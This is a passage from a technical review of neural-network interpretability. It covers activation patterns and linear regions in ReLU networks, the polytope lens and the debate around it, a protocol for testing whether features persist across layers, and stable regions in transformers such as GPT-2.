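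Craighero and colleagues illustrate this with seven inputs and three layers. The last layer's patterns divide the inputs into a group of two and a group of five. Both inputs in the smaller group have the same predicted label, so it stays whole. The larger group has mixed labels. One input separates from it at layer 2 and another at layer 1, leaving three inputs that share a label and have the same patterns at every layer.

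They then applied the algorithm to three networks trained on MNIST for 500 epochs (passes through the training data):

| Neurons in the five layers | Accuracy | Average group size |
|---|---|---|
| 32, 32, 32, 32, 32 | 98.3% | About 4 |
| 32, 16, 12, 10, 8 | 97.2% | About 5 |
| 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 95.8% | About 3 |

Correctly classified images were typically in much larger groups than misclassified ones, most of which were alone. Craighero and colleagues also counted forgetting events, in which the network misclassified an image it had classified correctly in the previous epoch. Images with more of these events tended to be in small groups. The researchers suggest that an image's group size reflects how easy it is for the network to classify.

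The single-image groups among the errors may partly result from the algorithm splitting groups by predicted label, as with the agreement between groups and labels. Misclassified images often lie near a decision boundary, where images with the same last-layer pattern can have different predicted labels. The algorithm keeps dividing groups with mixed predictions, which tends to isolate single images. The forgetting events are more independent evidence because the algorithm doesn't use the training history, but images near a decision boundary are probably also easier to forget. Craighero and colleagues didn't compare their groups with those from an untrained network or from shuffled patterns.

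The algorithm can also stop while a group still has mixed labels. Suppose we label the inputs to the worked network by whether the output exceeds 0.5. In each of the four regions between 0 and 1, the output ranges from 0 to 1, so half of each region gets each label. Dividing the inputs by layer-2 pattern gives no information gain, so the algorithm returns the whole dataset as one group. Craighero and colleagues call patterns crossed by a decision boundary "unstable". They propose testing whether networks are more confident about inputs with stable patterns.

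### Clusters of patterns within one layer

Srivastava and colleagues examined the patterns of one layer, usually the last hidden layer, rather than following inputs through several layers. They identified their ten digit clusters by eye in a plot made with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Some misclassified digits lay in the cluster for the wrong class, so the clusters follow the network's predictions more closely than the true labels.

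They also used the patterns directly for classification, giving each test image the label most common among the training images with the nearest patterns. On MNIST, this made about as many errors as the network itself. On harder datasets, it did worse than the network:

| Dataset | Network's error | Error using nearest patterns |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 9.94% | 11.36% |
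| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 34.49% | 43.63% |
| ImageNet (large photographs, 1,000 classes), weaker network | 19.2% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet, stronger network | 13.5% | 20.38% |

For ImageNet, an error means the correct class isn't among the top five guesses. The CIFAR networks used maxout units instead of ReLUs, so each bit records whether a unit had the largest value in its small group. When Srivastava and colleagues found the nearest images using the numerical values of those units, the errors were 10.11 and 41.37 per cent. Reducing the values to bits raised the errors by only 1.25 and 2.26 percentage points.

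So patterns near the output retain most of the class information that this simple method can use. But an input's nearest neighbours can reveal its class even when that class consists of many separate groups. These results also don't show whether a group at the last hidden layer has a counterpart at an earlier one.

Activation patterns are easier to follow through training than across layers, because each bit in the pattern belongs to the same neuron before and after an update. Srivastava and colleagues found that the average neuron switched on or off for about 20 per cent of the MNIST training images between early epochs, and for less than 5 per cent after about three epochs.

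In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) compared changes in activation patterns with changes in weights for 18 combinations of network and dataset. After every training step, they measured the share of pattern bits that had flipped on a fixed set of validation inputs and the average change in the weights. They scaled each series to its own range, averaged it over training, and divided the weight average by the pattern average. The ratio averaged 3.85, which they interpret as patterns settling earlier than weights.

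The ratios behind this average vary widely between architectures. The ratio was 12 for a version of GPT-2 with ReLUs, between 1.05 and 1.23 for three of the four fully connected networks, and 0.71 for the fourth, which was trained on MNIST. The ratio also compares total amounts of change, not when patterns and weights settle. If patterns do settle early, matches between layers found late in training should change little from one saved version of the network to the next, but that repeatability wouldn't make the matches meaningful.

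Groups of activation patterns are also useful for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, divide the training inputs by class and then group those in each class by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns. They use complete linkage, which measures the distance between two groups by their two most distant members and so favours compact groups. For each group, they record the lowest and highest pre-activation of each neuron. To score a new input, they count the neurons whose pre-activations fall outside a group's ranges, and take the lowest count among the predicted class's groups.

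For convolutional networks, which apply the same filter at many positions in an image, Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the bits with the share of positions where each filter is on. Shifting an image slightly can change many individual bits but should have little effect on these shares, so they are a sensible choice for matching layers too. They report that the method separates familiar from unfamiliar images well on standard benchmarks. This supports using the groups as a compact description of familiar data. It doesn't test whether the groups persist across layers, because the method combines the monitored layers instead of matching one with the next, and it keeps the classes separate from the start.

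### Merging regions with similar maps

Two regions can have different patterns and still apply nearly the same affine map. Sattelberg and colleagues tested how far they could merge such regions. For each of the ten outputs of an MNIST classifier, they collected the weights and offset of the local affine map at all 60,000 training images. They used k-means to group these into a chosen number of clusters, each with a centre. For each test image, they replaced the local map for each output with the nearest cluster centre and classified the image from the resulting outputs.

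| Clusters per output | Dense | Convolutional | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 96.03% | 98.07% | 99.08% | 98.92% |
| 1 | 86.79% | 67.66% | 9.74% | 14.32% |
| 10 | 92.31% | 86.39% | 96.60% | 81.66% |
| 100 | 94.34% | 93.82% | 96.89% | 84.58% |
| 1,000 | 95.08% | 95.86% | 96.95% | 89.82% |
| 10,000 | 95.54% | 96.96% | 97.52% | 93.81% |

Merging reduced accuracy in every case, even with 10,000 clusters, or an average of six training images per cluster. Still, Inception kept 96.6 per cent accuracy with only ten clusters per output. In the 2023 journal version, Sattelberg and colleagues conclude that Inception is highly redundant on this task, while ResNet's regions can't easily be simplified in this way. They also write that every network except ResNet keeps much of its accuracy with as few as ten clusters. This seems to overstate the convolutional network's result,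 since its error rate rises from about 2 to 14 per cent.

Each output has its own ten clusters, so ten outputs allow up to $10^{10}$ combinations, not just ten regions. The method also needs the original network to calculate each test image's local map before it can choose a cluster. These maps run from the input to the output, so merging them doesn't match anything between hidden layers. The experiment supports grouping regions by what they compute, since many regions with different activation patterns can share an approximate map with a moderate loss of accuracy.

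### Patterns that guarantee an output

A score describes only the inputs in a dataset. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for layer patterns that guarantee an output for every possible input that matches them. Their patterns usually fix the states of only some of the neurons in a layer, so they cover more inputs than a pattern that fixes them all.

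To find candidate patterns, they record the on/off states of a layer's neurons for many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these states. Each path through the tree gives a pattern, which specifies the states of a few neurons. They discard any pattern whose inputs get different answers and rank the rest by how many inputs each covers. A solver called Reluplex then tries to prove that every input with the pattern gets the same answer. If it finds a counterexample, they fix the states of more neurons and try again. When a proof would take too long, they suggest checking the pattern on held-out data, which is faster but gives no guarantee.

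The test used a collision-avoidance network for drones, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The network takes measurements such as the distance to another aircraft and chooses one of five instructions. In a dataset of 384,221 inputs, one layer-5 pattern covered 109,417 inputs, all with the answer "clear of conflict". After two rounds of fixing the states of more neurons, the solver proved a version of this pattern within five minutes. That version may cover fewer inputs, because the count is for the original pattern.

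Gopinath and colleagues also extended the layer-5 pattern backwards by adding the states of all neurons in earlier layers. They proved 3,600 of these longer patterns, which together covered only 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 each. One layer pattern can therefore contain thousands of prefix regions that all lead to the same answer.

Such a guarantee covers the network's answer but not the reason for it. One pattern could include inputs that are clear of conflict because the other aircraft is far away and inputs that are clear because it is heading in another direction. Gopinath and colleagues also warn that a pattern from a layer too close to the output may collect all the inputs with a given answer, which reveals little about how the network reached it.

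Two patterns at different layers can guarantee the same answer and still cover different regions. In a small example by Gopinath and colleagues, the inputs are $x$ and $y$, and the first layer computes $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a-0.2b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5a+0.1b)$, and the network outputs class 1 if the first is larger. Pattern 10 (first unit active, second inactive) guarantees class 1 at either layer, but it covers a 90-degree wedge at layer 1 and a wedge of about 158 degrees at layer 2, which contains the smaller one. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the Jaccard overlap between the two wedges is 0.57.

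A solver can also prove relationships between patterns at different layers. To show that all inputs within certain ranges get the answer "clear of conflict", Gopinath and colleagues proved that those inputs have a particular layer-5 pattern, and that this pattern guarantees the answer. The two proofs took seven minutes in total, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. The same method could test whether a pattern at one layer implies a pattern at the next. In the small example, layer-1 pattern 10 implies layer-2 pattern 10, so the region with the first pattern lies entirely inside the region with the second. The reverse is false, because the input $(1,0)$ has layer-2 pattern 10 but layer-1 pattern 11.

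## Testing whether a group of regions has one meaning

Matching patterns across layers can show that the same inputs stay together, but not that they have anything meaningful in common. Black and colleagues make the most detailed case that groups of regions do have meanings, and call their approach the polytope lens. In experiments on InceptionV1 and GPT-2, they found many groups of inputs with an obvious common theme. But they also found directions with consistent meanings, and they didn't follow any group from one layer to the next.

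### From one map to one meaning

A group of nearby linear regions in a hidden layer's activation space could be a feature. A network can treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby regions, and inputs that it treats in nearly the same way probably have something in common as far as the network is concerned. This argument assumes that neighbouring regions, which normally differ in the state of one neuron, have nearly the same affine map.

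For a network with one hidden layer, it is easy to calculate how much a single neuron changes the map. Let $w_k$ be the neuron's incoming weights and $c_k$ its outgoing weights. Finkel and colleagues show that switching the neuron on adds the matrix

$$c_k\,w_k^\top$$

to the map from input to output, whichever other neurons are on. (They study networks without biases, but here a bias would affect only the offset.) Black and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between two maps by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a single neuron, this equals $\lVert c_k\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert$. A neuron with huge incoming weights is therefore harmless if its outgoing weights are tiny.

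Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons, half of them on, and their contributions are equally large and unrelated. The squared norms of the contributions then roughly add, so switching $K$ neurons changes the map by about $\sqrt{2K/n}$ of its own size. With 1,000 neurons, switching one changes the map by about 4 per cent, ten by 14 per cent and 100 by 45 per cent. This supports the argument for patterns that differ in a few bits. But if one neuron's contribution is 20 times as large as the others', switching it on changes the map by nearly 90 per cent.

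Black and colleagues explicitly assume that no neuron has unusually large weights, but they report no measurements of how much the maps differ. Lee Sharkey, a coauthor, conceded in an online forum discussion that the difference across a boundary can be arbitrarily large if nothing limits the weights.

In deeper networks, the effect of switching on a neuron also depends on where the input is. In the worked network, which has one input and two layers of two neurons, the second neuron of layer 2 switches on as $x$ rises past 0.25, changing the slope of the output by −8. It also switches on as $x$ falls past 0.75, changing the slope by +8. Anyone relying on similar patterns having similar maps should check this by computing the Jacobians at many pairs of inputs and comparing their differences with the Hamming distances between the activation patterns.

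Similar affine maps don't guarantee similar meanings. A classifier with no hidden neurons applies one affine map to every input, so images of cats and dogs share a region even if the classifier can tell them apart. In a large network, the regions are so small that inputs in the same region usually resemble each other. But this may only be because their activations are close together, in which case the region boundaries don't help explain the resemblance.

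### Clusters in InceptionV1 and GPT-2

Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. They looked for these groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and leaves out isolated ones.

In InceptionV1, each point was the vector of activations at one fixed position in an image. In GPT2-small, the points came from the 3,072 ordinary neurons inside each layer. According to Sharkey, these points came from six of the 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) in each sequence, evenly spaced and not among the first 100.

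Most of the clusters seemed to have a single meaning. One layer of InceptionV1 had clusters for particular types of animal. GPT2-small had clusters for strings of DNA and, in later layers, for specific emotional states.

Clustering the activation patterns by Hamming distance also worked. GPT-2's activation function is smooth, so a neuron counted as on if its value was above a threshold. In an early layer, the clustering grouped "http" with "https", and in a later one it grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. Patterns that covered several layers up to the output gave clusters for references to figures and tables, decimal points, and spans of time. Black and colleagues were mildly surprised that patterns work so well, since a pattern discards the sizes of the activations. They attribute this to the pattern confining the activations to a small region, which preserves much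 of the information about size.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Black and colleagues judged the clusters by reading examples, and they don't say how many counted as "the majority". They were unsure how to describe one cluster, which they labelled as words followed by commas, or perhaps conjunctive pronouns. The decimal-point cluster contains multiplication exercises, questions about ranking numbers and measurements from chemistry papers. It has one meaning if you group text by the presence of a decimal point, but several if you group it by topic. Three of the examples printed for a cluster in GPT2-small's first layer are the same stretch of dialogue, so they aren't independent.

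The clustering experiments also did not include an untrained network for comparison. Black and colleagues themselves expect any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations or patterns to find clusters that each have one meaning, because networks compute approximately smooth functions. If they are right, the clusters would appear whether or not region boundaries mattered.

A forum reader distinguished two claims. The first is that a network gives similar inputs similar activations, which is unsurprising. The second is that a single direction with several meanings can be divided into stretches with one meaning each. One could test the second claim by grouping inputs by how far along such a direction their activations lie, then checking whether each group has one meaning. The reader thought a positive result would be strong evidence for the polytope lens. Sharkey's description of the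 method shows that the experiment clustered whole activation vectors, which tests only the first claim.

### Boundaries within and between classes

Another prediction was that boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings. Black and colleagues measured this for pairs of images. If $z$ and $z'$ are the activation vectors of two images at some layer, and $s(z)$ and $s(z')$ are the patterns of the layers from there to the output, the density is

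$$\frac{\text{Hamming distance between } s(z) \text{ and } s(z')}{\lVert z-z'\rVert}$$

Dividing by the distance is necessary because the activations of images from different classes tend to be further apart, so more boundaries would separate them even if the boundaries were evenly spread.

In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes ($t=-14.7$, $p=3.8\times10^{-46}$). An untrained network did not show this difference. The gap in the trained network widened towards the output, as Black and colleagues had expected, because two pictures of dogs may consist of different lines and curves but will both contain fur and a dog's face.

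A $t$ statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and the standard error shrinks as the number of pairs grows. A value of −14.7 is therefore good evidence that a difference exists, but not that it is large. Black and colleagues call the difference small, and the axis of their chart starts at 80 per cent of the average density. The $p$-value is probably too low, because many pairs share an image and so aren't independent.

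The density formula is also approximate, because it misses any neuron that switches on and then off again between two activations. The number of differing bits can't exceed the number of neurons, so the ratio eventually falls as the distance grows. This should make pairs from different classes look less dense, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

Black and colleagues also moved gradually from one image's activations to another's, estimating the density of linear regions around each point along the path. They averaged the results over 200 paths. In one example, the density was highest in the middle, where the network's answer passed through several other classes, but they describe this trend as relatively weak. In the lower layers, the average density rose around the halfway point, which they interpret as a sign that the path had left the range of typical activations. Some of the boundaries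 between two classes may therefore lie among activations that no real image produces, rather than along a border between two meanings.

The experiment supports the claim that training places slightly more boundaries between image classes than within them. This result is an average over pairs, so it doesn't show that the boundary of any particular group of regions matches the edge of a concept.

### Scaling an activation vector

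Finally, Black and colleagues predicted that boundaries mark the limits of the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning. Scaling an activation vector up or down should therefore change the network's answer mainly where the vector crosses many boundaries.

They tested this in an early layer of InceptionV1. As they scaled a vector down, the density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin. The same peak appeared when they started from random noise, but not in an untrained network. They describe the peak as a shell of boundaries around the origin. When they scaled the vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the network's answer still changed many times. They concluded that the prediction was only partly right, and that boundaries mark at most the lower limit of a direction's range.

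The changes at large scales are easy to explain, because an affine map can change its answer without any neuron switching. Suppose that, once the vector is long enough to have crossed its last boundary, the scores for two classes depend on the scaling factor $s$ as follows:

$$\text{cougar}=2s+1,\qquad \text{cheetah}=3s-1$$

The network outputs "cougar" for $s<2$ and "cheetah" for $s>2$, although the vector stays in one region. The constants 1 and −1 come from the biases. Without the biases, both scores would be proportional to $s$ and their order would never change.

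In a network with biases, a change of answer under scaling doesn't show that any neuron crossed a threshold. This also weakens one of the arguments for looking at regions, because Black and colleagues used their scaling experiments to argue that neurons crossing their thresholds can change what a direction represents.

The untrained network was a poor control for this experiment. Its later activations converged on the same output whatever the input, so its prediction could never change. Black and colleagues suspect a quirk of their version of InceptionV1 caused this, perhaps in its batch normalisation, but they didn't investigate. If they used the same network as the control for boundary density, that comparison may be affected too.

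### Directions with consistent meanings

Black and colleagues also looked for directions that keep one meaning across many regions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of positive amounts of a few shared directions. They extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT2-small and separately clustered that layer's activation patterns. They then checked which clusters contained the activation vectors most similar to each direction.

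Most of the directions had a single meaning, even though the individual neurons still looked highly polysemantic. A strong version of the polytope lens would predict mixed results, because a direction crosses many boundaries and could change its meaning along the way. Black and colleagues also found directions with a single meaning in InceptionV1. They conclude that some directions mean the same thing in all of a layer's regions, which suggests that the maps in those regions are similar enough for the boundaries not to matter.

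The charts include only the activations most similar to each direction, which leaves a gap in the test. Black and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who warned in 2021 that a neuron's strongest examples can make it look simpler than it is. The same could be true of these directions. The similarity measure also ignores the length of a vector, so the result covers only lengths that occur in real data. Still, the result is evidence against the strong version, and it comes from the researchers who had the most reason to hope for the opposite.

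Another disadvantage of clustering, compared with using directions, is that each input belongs to only one cluster. Black and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to allowing only one active feature at a time. Suppose images can have any combination of 20 properties, such as showing a duck or being taken on a sunny day. Twenty directions can describe every combination, but clustering would need about a million clusters, one for each combination. They partly defend clustering by arguing that thresholds may make the network treat each combination differently, in which case each combination behaves like a separate feature.

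A reader on the forum asked how regions could help combine a sunny day with a duck. With directions, you can add the two vectors. For regions, the reader suggested finding the neurons that tend to be in the same state for all sunny pictures, then switching the duck's neurons to match. Sharkey called this one of the major open questions for the polytope lens. He said that a cluster has "one meaning" only at some level of abstraction, and that the meaning could be a combination of simpler features that clustering can't separate. He proposed looking for directions in the space of patterns instead, but expected them to interact, so adding them wouldn't always work.

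### Other objections and replies

The most basic objection on the forum was that every ReLU network maps regions to regions, even one with random weights. The polytope lens is therefore mathematically correct, but that isn't evidence that it helps anyone understand what a network has learned. The reader who raised this objection also argued that looking for directions doesn't require the network to be linear, because the nonlinear steps can turn the meaningful directions of one layer into those of the next. The task is then to explain how they do this.

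Sharkey argued that regions are needed only for what a perfectly linear model can't explain, but that any explanation has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere. Both sides therefore agree that thresholds matter, but disagree about whether a region is a unit of meaning or only part of the mechanism that connects such units. The experiments above don't settle this, since similar inputs would cluster under either view.

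Sharkey also pointed out that directions and regions can both be meaningful. He was replying to a reader who had noted that transformers rescale their activations before each layer, which could favour directions. He wrote that the regions will "essentially be directions" if all the boundaries pass through the origin.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $c$ multiplies every pre-activation by $c$. No pre-activation changes sign, so the input stays in its region. As Finkel and colleagues note, the regions of such a network are cones, which extend outwards from the origin without limit. Each direction lies in a single cone, and scaling an input by a positive number never changes the class the network predicts.

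Even so, a cone usually contains many directions, and adding another vector to one in the cone can give a vector outside it. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ is on for every positive multiple of $(1,0)$. But if the input $(1,0)$ is combined with another feature, represented by $(0,2)$, the sum is $(1,2)$ and the neuron is off. So a direction with one meaning on its own may not keep it when combined with others, and regions could still be useful for describing such combinations.

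Another reader proposed studying the functions that map the network's inputs to each layer's activations, instead of studying regions. On this view, scaling up an activation takes the later layers outside the range they were trained on, and researchers can directly measure how much the output of those layers changes. This approach also works for smooth activation functions. Sharkey replied that the polytope lens can handle smooth functions too, by replacing the ones and zeros with values in between. He agreed that the scaling experiment isn't surprising from every point of view, but said it was only meant to challenge people who treat features as directions without specifying the lengths at which the features keep their meaning.

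The experiments are hard to replicate. Sharkey said there were no plans to release the code, because much of it relied on internal infrastructure. A reader who tried HDBSCAN on GPT-2 also reported that the maintainer of one implementation advises against using it directly on vectors with 768 entries. Black and colleagues clustered vectors with four times as many entries.

### Representational flow

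All of these experiments examine groups at one layer at a time. To follow groups between layers, Black and colleagues propose "representational flow", in which distant inputs with similar meanings, such as two very different pictures of cats, converge and nearby inputs with different meanings diverge. The regions' affine maps have to produce these movements, and two activation vectors with the same direction but different lengths can take different paths.

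Convergence is a looser idea than overlap, because the inputs only have to end up close together, not at the same point. It also differs from the merging of suffix regions, which happens in every network, so testing for it requires a measure that could show no convergence. A simple one is the share of neurons in a layer whose states differ between two inputs. This share doesn't depend on the order or scale of the neurons, so it can be compared across layers if it is divided by the average for all pairs at the same layer. If the ratio for pairs of cat inputs falls with depth in a trained network but not in an untrained one, the cat inputs converge.

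Black and colleagues illustrate the idea with a diagram but don't test it. Two methods come close to what a test would need. *PathFinder* (2022) clusters each hidden layer's activations separately and draws arrows between clusters in successive layers. Wider arrows mean that more inputs pass from one cluster to the other, so the wide arrows show the network's main "decision paths" and the thin ones show rare cases. *Cluster Paths* (2025) describes each input by the sequence of clusters it passes through, so an input in cluster 2, then 5, then 1 has the path (2, 5, 1). The hypothesis is that inputs with the same path go through the same intermediate concepts.

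Both methods cluster activations rather than activation patterns, so they don't test whether region boundaries matter. One could cluster the patterns instead, but any network, even an untrained one, would produce some paths, and paths quickly become unique as they get longer. With ten clusters in each of five layers, there are 100,000 possible paths, more than the number of images in many datasets. Shared paths can suggest candidates for a persistent feature, but the candidates' meaning needs a separate test.

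### A protocol for testing a persistent feature

Researchers should fix the labels before testing, because the choice of labels can decide whether something seems to have one meaning. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) demonstrates this with two hand-built networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane. It calls one monosemantic and the other polysemantic, but notes that rotating the input axes by 45 degrees would swap these descriptions. Researchers should therefore write down the properties they will test, such as "contains a dog" or "is outdoors", before looking at any groups. They should also find groups in one part of the data and test them on another, keeping passages from the same document, or near-identical images, in the same part.

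The next step is to choose a group of regions at one layer, say layer 3, without using labels or later layers. The group needs a rule for whether a new input belongs to it, such as "every input whose layer pattern differs from a reference pattern in at most 40 bits", rather than just a list of examples. Several values of the cut-off should give similar results, because otherwise the group may be an accident of the one chosen.

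The researchers then cluster layer 7 in the same way and predict which of its groups is the counterpart, using only the first part of the data. They should say in advance how much overlap on the held-out inputs would count as a match. This threshold should be higher than both the overlap in several untrained networks and the overlap that remains after shuffling the inputs within each class. If no group at layer 7 reaches it, the feature doesn't persist, even though the researchers can still follow its inputs.

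The researchers check the group's meaning only afterwards, on held-out inputs and separately at each layer. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of data points and distinguish three increasingly strong ways a model can learn one: detection, separation and approximation. If a concept is a set, the check needs both the share of the group that belongs to the concept and the share of the concept that the group contains. Suppose a group contains 200 held-out images, of which 180 show dogs, while the whole held-out set has 1,000 images of dogs. The group is 90 per cent dogs but contains only 18 per cent of the dogs, so it may represent something narrower, such as dogs on grass. Testing pictures of dogs indoors and of grass without dogs would help to find out. A persistent feature should pass these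 checks with the same description at both layers.

Interventions that test whether a group has one meaning are hard to design. In a network without skip connections, replacing an input's entire activation vector at one layer with a group member's makes the later layers behave exactly as they do for that member. This would happen for any group, even a meaningless one, so the change has to be smaller. But pushing an activation just over a region boundary may have no visible effect, because the output of a ReLU network is continuous and crossing a boundary changes only its slope.

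In the worked network, for example, the second layer receives a quantity $t$, and one of its neurons switches on at $t=0.5$. Raising $t$ from 0.45 to 0.55 switches the neuron on but leaves the output at 0.9. The difference between the two regions appears only when one makes the same change inside each. Raising $t$ from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the output from 0.6 to 0.8, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 reduces the output from 0.8 to 0.6.

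A better intervention therefore applies the same small change to the activations of members and non-members at layer 3 and compares how the output responds. If the group has a role of its own, the output should respond similarly for its members and differently for other inputs, including those of the same class. The researchers should repeat this at layer 7, using the average change that the layer-3 intervention produces there, and check that the output responds in the same way. They should also move inputs out of the layer-3 group and check whether those inputs leave its predicted counterpart at layer 7 more often than after random changes of the same size.

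Finally, the test has to compare the regions with directions, using the same data, labels and interventions. A direction can also select a set of inputs, those whose activations lie beyond a chosen threshold along it. Both methods should use the same number of units, because a million clusters would have an unfair advantage over 64 directions.

Directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of sparse autoencoder assumes a particular geometry for concepts and can miss concepts with a different one. The comparison should therefore include more than one type, since regions might otherwise outperform directions only because the directions came from an unsuitable method. Regions should be most likely to outperform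 directions when activation vectors are unusually short or several features occur together, because thresholds matter most in those cases. If directions do equally well there, there is little reason to use regions as the unit of meaning.

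## Testing regions in transformers

Transformers generally have no linear regions in the strict sense, because their activation functions are usually smooth, their attention layers multiply activations together, and they rescale vectors before each layer. Some researchers have therefore looked for stable regions instead, within which small changes to an activation hardly alter the model's output. These seem to be much larger than linear regions, but their boundaries depend on the layer where researchers change the activations and the layer where they measure the effect.

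### What changes in a transformer

A transformer keeps a vector for each token in the prompt. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers, which are ordinary networks with one hidden layer of neurons, process each vector separately.

GPT-2's neurons use a smooth activation function called GELU:

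$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It is 0.001 at $z=-3$, 0.5 at $z=0$ and 0.999 at $z=3$, so a neuron switches on gradually and has no exact boundary. Far from zero, the neuron behaves almost like a ReLU.

The values between 0 and 1 that Sharkey suggested for smooth functions come from a 2018 paper by Balestriero and Baraniuk, separate from *Mad Max*. If we read each neuron's value as the probability that it is on, the map at an input is an average of the affine maps for all possible on/off patterns, weighted by each pattern's probability. For example, if two neurons have the values 0.9 and 0.3, pattern 10 (first on, second off) gets a weight of $0.9\times0.7=0.63$, pattern 11 gets 0.27, pattern 00 gets 0.07 and pattern 01 gets 0.03.

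This average gives the right output at that input, but it doesn't predict the effect of a small change in the input. At $z=1$, GELU's output is 0.84, which matches a line through the origin with slope 0.84, but GELU's actual slope there is 1.08. In a ReLU network, a region's affine map gives both the output and the slope. With soft patterns, every input also belongs partly to every region, so distinct regions require choosing a cut-off, as Black and colleagues did for GPT-2.

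Many newer models, including the Qwen2 and OLMo models discussed below, use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two linear functions of the layer's input, applies a smooth activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. Even if the activation function were an exact ReLU, an active neuron would output the product of two linear functions, which isn't affine, so fixing the signs of all the gates doesn't determine an affine map.

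Attention causes a similar problem. To update a token's vector, an attention layer scores that token against itself and each earlier token by multiplying entries of their vectors. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average linear functions of the vectors. Fixing the weights at their values for one prompt makes this step affine, but the resulting map is exact only where the weights have those values.

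Attention also makes a region depend on the rest of the prompt. The same vector at the last token can lead to different outputs when the earlier tokens differ. One can define regions for a single token's vector while holding the others fixed, or define them in the joint space of all the tokens' vectors. In Qwen2-0.5B, where each vector has 896 entries, the joint space for a ten-token prompt has 8,960 dimensions.

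### Does normalisation move a vector to another region?

Before each attention or MLP layer, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}$$

(LayerNorm also applies a learned scale and offset to each entry, which one can absorb into the next layer's weights and biases.)

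A commenter on Black and colleagues' forum post, who had studied how a network does modular addition, saw this rescaling as a problem for regions. Rescaling a vector leaves its features the same if they are directions, but if features are regions, it could move the vector into a different one and change its meaning. The divisor also depends on all the features present at once, so the model can't easily control it. The commenter suggested that training would therefore strongly favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions.

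Sharkey replied that this seemed reasonable. He said he and his coauthors hadn't thought much about LayerNorm in this context, and that it would be useful to know whether the pressure is real and strong enough to make regions unnecessary. Another comment raised the possibility that information about scale survives LayerNorm, because some GPT-2 models seem to have one very large direction in the residual stream. A component that is always much larger than the rest would keep LayerNorm's divisor nearly constant, so the other components would keep their sizes.

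A later forum post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, uses LayerNorm to rule out a different problem, that scaling up the residual stream could move it into another region of an MLP layer. This can happen in a network with biases and no normalisation. LayerNorm prevents it because multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its mean and standard deviation by the same number, which cancels in the formula (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Every positive multiple of a vector therefore reaches the MLP layer as the same point. The regions that matter are patches on a sphere, and each direction belongs to one patch.

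The post's title claims more than this, because the post calls a direction "monosemantic" if the layer applies the same affine map to all vectors along it, even if humans can't find one meaning for it. A reader also pointed out that the argument covers only vectors along that single direction, since adding other features can move the vector into another region, and the post's author agreed.

For example, suppose a neuron takes only the first entry of the normalised vector as input and has a bias of −1. The vector $(2,-2,0,0)$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so its first entry becomes 1.41 and the neuron is on. It stays on if we multiply the vector by ten. But if another feature adds $(0,0,4,-4)$, the standard deviation rises to 3.16, the first entry shrinks to 0.63 and the neuron switches off. The neuron gives no weight to the entries that changed, so this is the global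 effect that the original objection described.

The guarantee about scaling also covers only one layer. Suppose the residual stream is $x$ and the MLP layer adds $m$. If we multiply $x$ by ten, the layer still adds $m$, and the result is $10x+m$ instead of $x+m$. These vectors usually point in different directions, so later layers can respond differently.

Removing normalisation stops an added feature from shrinking all the others, but scaling a vector can then move it across a neuron's boundary again. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) extends a method for removing normalisation to work on GPT-2 XL. *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* warns that models designed without LayerNorm might be harder to interpret because of this effect of scaling.

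### Stable regions

One can avoid these obstacles by looking directly at how the output changes when an activation changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. Let $A$ and $B$ be the residual-stream vectors of the last token, after the first layer, for prompts $p_A$ and $p_B$. Let $F_{p_A}(X)$ be the last token's vector after the final layer when the model runs on $p_A$ with $X$ in place of $A$. They measured

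$$d(\alpha)=\big\lVert F_{p_A}(A)-F_{p_A}\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\rVert$$

at 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and divided each result by $d(1)$ to compare different pairs. If both activations lie in stable regions with a boundary between them, the curve should be flat, jump, and then be flat again.

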